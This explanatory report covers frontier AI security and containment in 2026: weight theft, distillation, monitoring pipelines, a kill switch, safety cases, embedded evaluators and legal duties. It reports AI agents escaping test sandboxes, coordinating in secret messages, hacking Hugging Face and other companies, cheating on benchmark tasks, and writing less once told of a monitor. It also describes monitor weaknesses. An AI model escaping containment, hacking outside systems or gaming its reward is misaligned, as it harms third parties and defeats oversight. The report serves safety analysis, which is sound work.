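The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. A thorough search of a fairly secure company and a quick search of an insecure one could both find 18,000 issues. The reassigned engineers and paused features are better evidence of effort, because the company set aside other work. They also show that a developer can make large improvements in a few months, although these were mostly changes to software, settings and access rather than the new buildings or specialised hardware that the highest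 security levels require.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Anthropic learned that Cathedral, a security startup, had broken into some of its business systems. Cathedral had been testing them through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers to find flaws. Its staff tried to break in for several days and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

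The agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and details of salaries and job offers. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. The agents did not access model weights or source code. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

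The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Inc. Russia, summarising a report in The Washington Post, says Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed industry practice and minimised its access to data. It sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

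Anthropic's separation between office systems and weights may have worked as intended, or Cathedral may never have seriously tested it, since neither company has described an attempt to reach the weights. The stolen office data could still help a later attack. A spy might use salary records to choose which employees to try to bribe, and messages between researchers could contain ideas that are valuable in themselves.

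### Stolen methods and distillation

A thief who takes training methods instead of a model's weights may be able to build better models for years, but does not get a finished one. Building those models requires chips and data, so stolen methods are most useful to a rival developer or a government with its own AI programme.

Methods are also much harder to protect, because a valuable one may be only a few lines of code. Heron 2's weights would take 20 years to copy out at 25 kilobits a second, but a 10-kilobyte description of how the company trained the model would take about three seconds. An engineer could also remember it. Many researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights. RAND has extended its scheme to cover this problem, with 44 attack vectors and five separate levels for protecting what it calls algorithmic insights.

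Distillation lets a company imitate another developer's model without breaking into its systems. The company sends the model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. For example, Microsoft researchers trained a smaller model called Orca on explanations written by GPT-4. The new model has different weights and usually imitates the original imperfectly. The original's safeguards still apply to each answer, so distillation is a poor way to obtain material that the model refuses to provide.

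RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, along with model extraction, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to work out the weights. Encrypting the weights or limiting who can copy them doesn't stop distillation, since the model is answering queries as usual. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of Heron 2's weights.

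A developer can instead limit how fast each account receives answers and look for suspicious patterns. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need 116 days to collect those million answers, but a hundred accounts would need 28 hours. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, but a careful imitator can make each one look like an ordinary customer's.

Outsiders can distill a model only once they can use it, so a developer that delays release also delays distillation. Delaying release does not delay theft of the weights or methods, because a thief can take them while the model is still in training.

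## Containing and monitoring a model while it is trained

Containment restricts what a model can access while its developer trains or tests it. It is separate from weight security, which keeps unauthorized people from accessing the model's weights. Even if guards and encryption kept every spy away from Heron 2's weights, the model could still attack a bank if its training software had an open internet connection. Perfect containment, in turn, would not stop a spy from bribing an administrator to steal the weights.

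Containing a model and protecting its weights from theft require many of the same measures. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder both for a thief to copy the weights and for the model to attack outsiders. Reliable logs and tight limits on permanent access also help with both. If a model takes control of the machines that store its own weights, it could try to send out a copy of itself, so containing the model would then also mean protecting the weights.

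A thief must first break into the developer's network, but a model in RL training already runs code there, often in thousands of copies. If each escape attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds is over 99.99%. RL can also make escapes more common by rewarding those that lead to a high score.

### The Hugging Face incident

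In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to help it decide what safeguards its released models would need. To see the most they could do, it used versions that refused less and ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model.

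OpenAI had not given the agents (separate running copies of a model, each with its own task) access to the internet or a way to communicate with each other. They gained both through previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then left each other messages, divided up the work and searched outside services for answers. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

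The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and they ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on outside services. Finally, the agents gained full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

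| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An agent first reaches the internet; an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents get back online |
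| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion itself, makes it public |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and it reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. Almost eight weeks passed between the first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the full extent of what had happened. The staff who handled the crash in early July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, so they treated it as an ordinary security problem and let the tests continue.

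OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It had concentrated on its main RL runs and its staff's coding agents, which it considered riskier. The tests also lacked the protections in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a developer cannot simply add these protections to every capability test, because they might also hide what the model can do, so tests without them depend unusually heavily on containment.

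The tasks themselves contributed. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this could not raise their scores. Some other agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop.

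Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to news reports that the models had gone "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributed the behaviour to a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do, with access it had given them. She is right that the models were pursuing a test score, but OpenAI had not given them access to the internet or to Hugging Face, and some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Khlaaf also said that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing, and events in the following months supported that claim.

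### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that other developers disclosed soon afterwards. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. That is one organisation for every 47,000 runs, so a smaller review could easily have missed the hacks.

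In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. A configuration mistake had given the model internet access. OpenAI reported that a configuration mistake at Irregular had also given models internet access in tests that were meant to be isolated. A developer therefore has to check its testers' containment as well as its own.

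During a test of its hacking ability in May, Gemini broke into three companies. Google disclosed this in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI changed its rules for frontier training in several steps between August and November. The basic rule is that models train without live internet access. They still practise with browsers and other software, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they browse an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most tests. It plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but has not said how they would need to improve.

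Under the November procedure, OpenAI puts three barriers around the model. A sandbox restricts what the model's code may do, a virtual machine separates that code from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these barriers, trying to get online or contact agents they should be isolated from.

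In September, OpenAI also published recommended practices for RL training, which do not cover use of the model after training. The Indian Express reports that the practices include storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can overwrite. This preserves evidence if a model tries to hide what it did or an engineer edits a file by mistake. OpenAI also advises developers to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that set its reward. Otherwise, a model might score better by writing innocent-looking reasoning, which would make monitors that read it less useful.

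Monitoring works in stages:

1. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token.
2. If they find something suspicious, reviewer models read the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigating agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to look.

The last stage exists because a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

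OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could keep working for about an hour after detection.

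OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies greatly between workloads. The company's total compute rises by a smaller percentage, because only part of it is monitored. Suppose Heron 2's maker uses 100 million GPU-hours in a year, including 40 million to run models with tools in training and tests. At 20%, monitoring that work would take another 8 million GPU-hours, or 8% of the original total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not charge its customers for the extra compute.

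### The September escape and the 35-second stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around the internet restrictions and reached another company's chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made to its safeguards after July were insufficient.

This time, monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the run did not stop automatically the way OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier, and the delay shows that such a rule helps little if staff are unsure when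 it applies.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It restarted training on 1 October.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs faster, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every job gets an identification number and must have an approved safety case if it involves agents. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, the model produces nothing more for that job. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to its model.

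OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models, which is more uniform than the code of individual jobs, so OpenAI can run the same check before every request. Researchers constantly change the job code, so a stop command there might not work when someone needed it.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. At 50 tokens a second, an agent could write another 1,750 tokens in that time, compared with 450,000 in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something orders the stop, and in September most of the delay came from making that decision.

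Cutting off a model also does not undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other software may keep running. If an agent has already started an attack program on an outside server, that program could continue without the agent.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. The incident therefore left enough evidence for an automated system to recognise it early, and any later version of the monitor should catch at least the same behaviour.

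The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding these particular behaviours, so a miss would have been surprising. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. A later model might write less, as Astra did when OpenAI told it about a monitor.

A recording of a past run cannot show how a model would respond to new safeguards, so a developer has to run the model again in a similar situation. OpenAI did this earlier in the year with a few past cases of misbehaviour by the long-running model that had posted to GitHub. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cautions that a model may act differently in a rerun,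 partly because nobody can reconstruct the original environment perfectly. So if nothing goes wrong in a rerun, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have tried the same thing.

Replaying bad incidents also does not show how often a monitor raises false alarms in ordinary work. If a monitor checked a million sessions a day and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, staff would receive 100 false alerts a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review. People who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions, or how often it has used Control Room to stop a job.

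The September escape is better evidence of the monitor's value because the monitor detected it during a live run. But it is only one case, and OpenAI cannot count undetected escapes.

### Published practice at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited outgoing traffic and added monitoring to protect its weights, and these measures also help to contain its models. In August, after disclosing its three break-ins, the company said it did not need to slow down, but by November it had announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

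Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against models that might undermine human control. The company accepted that this might not be enough once a model could reason in ways that people cannot monitor.

OpenAI has published more details than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including alert times, a stopping time and the cost of monitoring, but that does not make its containment the best of the three. It published most of these details after the most serious known incident, and a company that had contained its models well from the start would have had less to explain. If the other two published the same figures, outsiders could compare how quickly each company detects and stops an escape.

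### Rebuilding containment for each stronger model

A sandbox that holds one model may fail with the next, so a developer might have to rebuild its containment for every generation. OpenAI's experience is good evidence for this objection. Its earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a sandbox's limits, but the long-running model searched for an hour until it found a way through.

After July, OpenAI reduced the number of services that connected its training systems to the outside, but kept some for functions such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. Almost all of them had flaws that gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions further, but a more capable attacker may find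 others.

The objection is strongest against containment that depends on finding and fixing individual flaws. Removing a connection altogether is more lasting, because even a very capable model cannot exploit a service that is no longer there. Protected records and an outside stop mechanism should also remain useful from one generation to the next, provided the model cannot reach the systems that run them. Some of the failures in 2026 began with configuration mistakes, which developers can look for without knowing how capable the next model will be.

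Complete isolation is hard to maintain because researchers need to get results out of the cluster, and a model that does real work for employees needs access to their systems.

Developers can also use better models to strengthen their defences. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But before Heron 2's large RL run starts on 15 June, its developer can attack the sandboxes with Heron 1 and with a pretrained Heron 2 that has had little practice with tools. Neither is as capable as the model those sandboxes will hold by August, so the company has to repeat the attacks with new checkpoints during the run and pause the run whenever a checkpoint escapes.

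## Safety cases, outside evaluators and legal duties

On 15 June 2027, someone has to decide whether Heron 2's sandboxes, monitors and test results are good enough to start its large RL run. Today, that person would work for the company that wants the model. Other people can check the company's reasons if it sets them out in a safety case and lets them see the evidence. A law could also override the company's decision, though few laws cover decisions made during development.

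### What a safety case contains

A safety case argues that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have written them for decades. Anthropic adopted the UK AI Security Institute's definition when it sketched safety cases for advanced models, and thought a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It did not expect anyone to prove mathematically that a model is safe in the real world. Ideally, a case would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

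A safety case has four parts:

- the claim, which states what is safe, for what use and for how long
- the evidence, such as test results and records of earlier runs
- the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim
- the assumptions, which must also be true for the argument to work

A test report contains only evidence, such as a record that Heron 1 attacked a sandbox 300 times and never got out. A safety case also has to explain why those failed attacks justify training Heron 2 in the same sandbox, and what would make that reasoning wrong.

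*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Heron 2's developer expects the model to be very good at hacking, so it can't argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer also has little evidence about how the model will behave after RL, so its case for starting the run has to depend mainly on control.

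### A short safety case for starting an RL run

| Part | Heron 2's RL run |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 15 June to 31 August, the chance that Heron 2 escapes and harms anyone outside the company is below 1% |
| Argument | To do harm, Heron 2 must get through the barriers and then act before monitoring stops it. Even if it makes 200 serious attempts, the barriers and monitoring will almost certainly stop them all |
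| Evidence | Heron 1 and the pretrained Heron 2 attacked the barriers 300 times without success. Engineers staged 600 escapes, and monitoring stopped every one in time |
| Assumptions | Heron 2 makes no more than 200 serious attempts; the staged escapes resemble real ones; an agent that beats the barriers is no more likely than others to evade monitoring; Heron 2 in August is no better at escaping or hiding than the models in the tests |

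The 3/n rule for clean test results puts each attempt's chance of beating the barriers at no more than about 1% (3/300) and the share of escapes that monitoring misses at no more than 0.5% (3/600). At those limits, about 1 attempt in 20,000 would get past both, so the chance of at least one harmful escape in 200 attempts would be just under 1%.

The last assumption is the weakest, because the company is running RL to make Heron 2 more capable. If by August the model gets past the barriers in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful escape rises to about 10%. If it also evades monitoring 10% of the time, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds and that chance rises to 87%. The company would have made no mistake in its June tests, but further training would have made the results out of date.

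One remedy is to make the safety case expire every two weeks. The company would have to renew it five times before the end of August, each time with new attacks by the latest checkpoint. The case would still need some margin, because the model keeps improving between renewals.

### OpenAI's aim and the objections to it

OpenAI adopted safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in its RL guidelines of 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. It warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The company was still developing a framework to codify its practices, but by November it required an approved safety case for any research job involving agents.

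The caveat is reasonable because an AI developer has few records that apply to its next model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A nuclear engineer, by contrast, can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records on similar valves, and the valve works the same way during an inspection.

Safety cases have also failed in mature industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An AI company has the same problem, plus a commercial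 reason to finish quickly. It could ask a second team to write the case against starting the run, and give both cases to whoever decides.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy what works and scientists could judge how well the investigators did their job.

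Cotra is right that a neat argument cannot make up for missing science. But a company still has to decide whether to start its next training run, and writing a safety case at least forces it to state its assumptions, so that outsiders can investigate the weakest one.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are fairly close to safety cases, and METR's reviews of them show what a critical reader can contribute. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied substantially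 on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see, so nobody could have checked much of the case without an outside reviewer.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually been given access to models late and for a short time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. The developer could also control what testers published. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

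An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-level access. The evaluator can follow a model through training and learn about problems that nobody thought to mention to outsiders. Amodei proposed the arrangement in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

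Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasoning for outside evaluation. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. They should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted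 information.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute.

thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but argues that companies have not fully delivered employee-like access, because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and awkward. The ban on architecture could matter. If a company designs a model to do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, an evaluator who can't see the design may overestimate how much a monitor can catch.

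Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent inspectors. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which banks cannot do with their inspectors. An evaluator who criticises a company too strongly might not be invited back. METR reduces the financial pressure by relying on donations and taking no payment for assessments. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs the companies' permission to get access.

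OpenAI had tried a more limited version in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

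The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Another could have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

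The pilot produced results that a test through an ordinary customer account could not have, because customers cannot see OpenAI's monitoring code. It is good evidence that evaluators should get more access than customers have and be allowed to return to check the fixes.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was also short. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI, unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They examined events from 26 June to 13 July, but not OpenAI's repairs or the earlier episodes during training. The investigation could therefore explain much of the attack but not establish whether OpenAI was ready to resume training.

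### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study yet of how fast a frontier developer is progressing. This matters for safety cases because a developer that underestimates its rate of progress will also underestimate its next model. Anthropic and METR arranged the study separately, before they set up the embedded team.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's study of Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

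METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pretraining and RL, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys and a forecast for a future model. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore took their scores from Anthropic's records instead of measuring them.

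METR's main public measurement uses AECI, the Anthropic index that Kaplan also used to score OpenAI's models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

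The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Someone who followed only public releases could easily have missed the acceleration.

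METR also asked what had caused the acceleration. The team was confident that training compute had not grown faster. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

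In an interview, one researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to write, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon and still have to wait for chips to run them. Staff saw early signs of fully autonomous AI contributions, but these were not yet important to the main parts of model training.

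METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Most of the team supported the overall estimate that progress had roughly doubled. That estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. By contrast, in an earlier pilot covering four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the redactions concealed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

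Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

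This is a fair reason not to publish a training method, but a less convincing reason for nobody outside METR to check the analysis. Anthropic could give the full report to a second evaluator or a government body under the same confidentiality rules. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the report.

The public evidence shows that some acceleration is likely. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement of how large it is, since an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no change and 2.9 would mean nearly three years' progress in one year.

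METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

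The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a personal comment, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

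Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The study therefore provides no outside confirmation of any figure Anthropic gives for that division.

### Legal duties at each step

| Rule | Step | What the developer must do | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Training to release | Assess risks throughout; continue development only if the risks are acceptable; report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Yes, but the company judges the risks |
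| California SB 53 | Internal deployment and release | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; publish a report with each new model | Only if the company's own framework calls for a stop |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No single step | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No direct power |
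| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No single step | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 | No direct power |
| US government testing | Release | Submit the most powerful models 30 days in advance | No, and it is only a request |
| White House accord | Training to release | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, and it is voluntary |

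The EU code comes closest to setting a condition on training. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with development only if they determine that a model's systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) are acceptable. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duties in the underlying AI Act are mandatory. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission's clearest power to stop a model therefore applies to its sale in Europe, which comes months after a training run like Heron 2's begins.

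California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. It also requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so a promise to pause can become legally binding. A company can avoid this by making only modest promises in the document it writes for the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi sees this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real decisions. OpenAI also has two separate documents.

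The fines are small as well. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about 0.5% of RAND's figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that wanted to finish a training run could easily afford the fine.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law with this requirement. But a company could train and release a whole generation of models between two audits.

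Federal testing happens later in development. The White House has asked companies to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish the framework's details. Semafor reports that safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Its writer replied that the government has few settled testing methods to hide, and that advance access mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities. If so, completing the process does not certify that a model is safe.

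On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

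Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise while hiring auditors who apply very different standards. Amodei has since called for legislation that would include independently audited risk reports.

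In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board committee review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

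If Heron 2's maker signed the accord and hired its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor would have 60 days before pretraining started on 1 March. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic studying one question. An audit of that length would end in the third week of March, and the accord would not require the company to delay pretraining until then.

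## Delaying a generation until preparation is finished

If an audit of Heron 2's safeguards would end almost three weeks after pretraining is due to start, the company can delay pretraining by three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions like this in 2026. News reports called all of them pauses or slowdowns, although the companies stopped quite different things.

### What each kind of delay stops

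| Delay | What the company stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed training | Starting or continuing a run for a new model | Sale of existing models, research, smaller runs |
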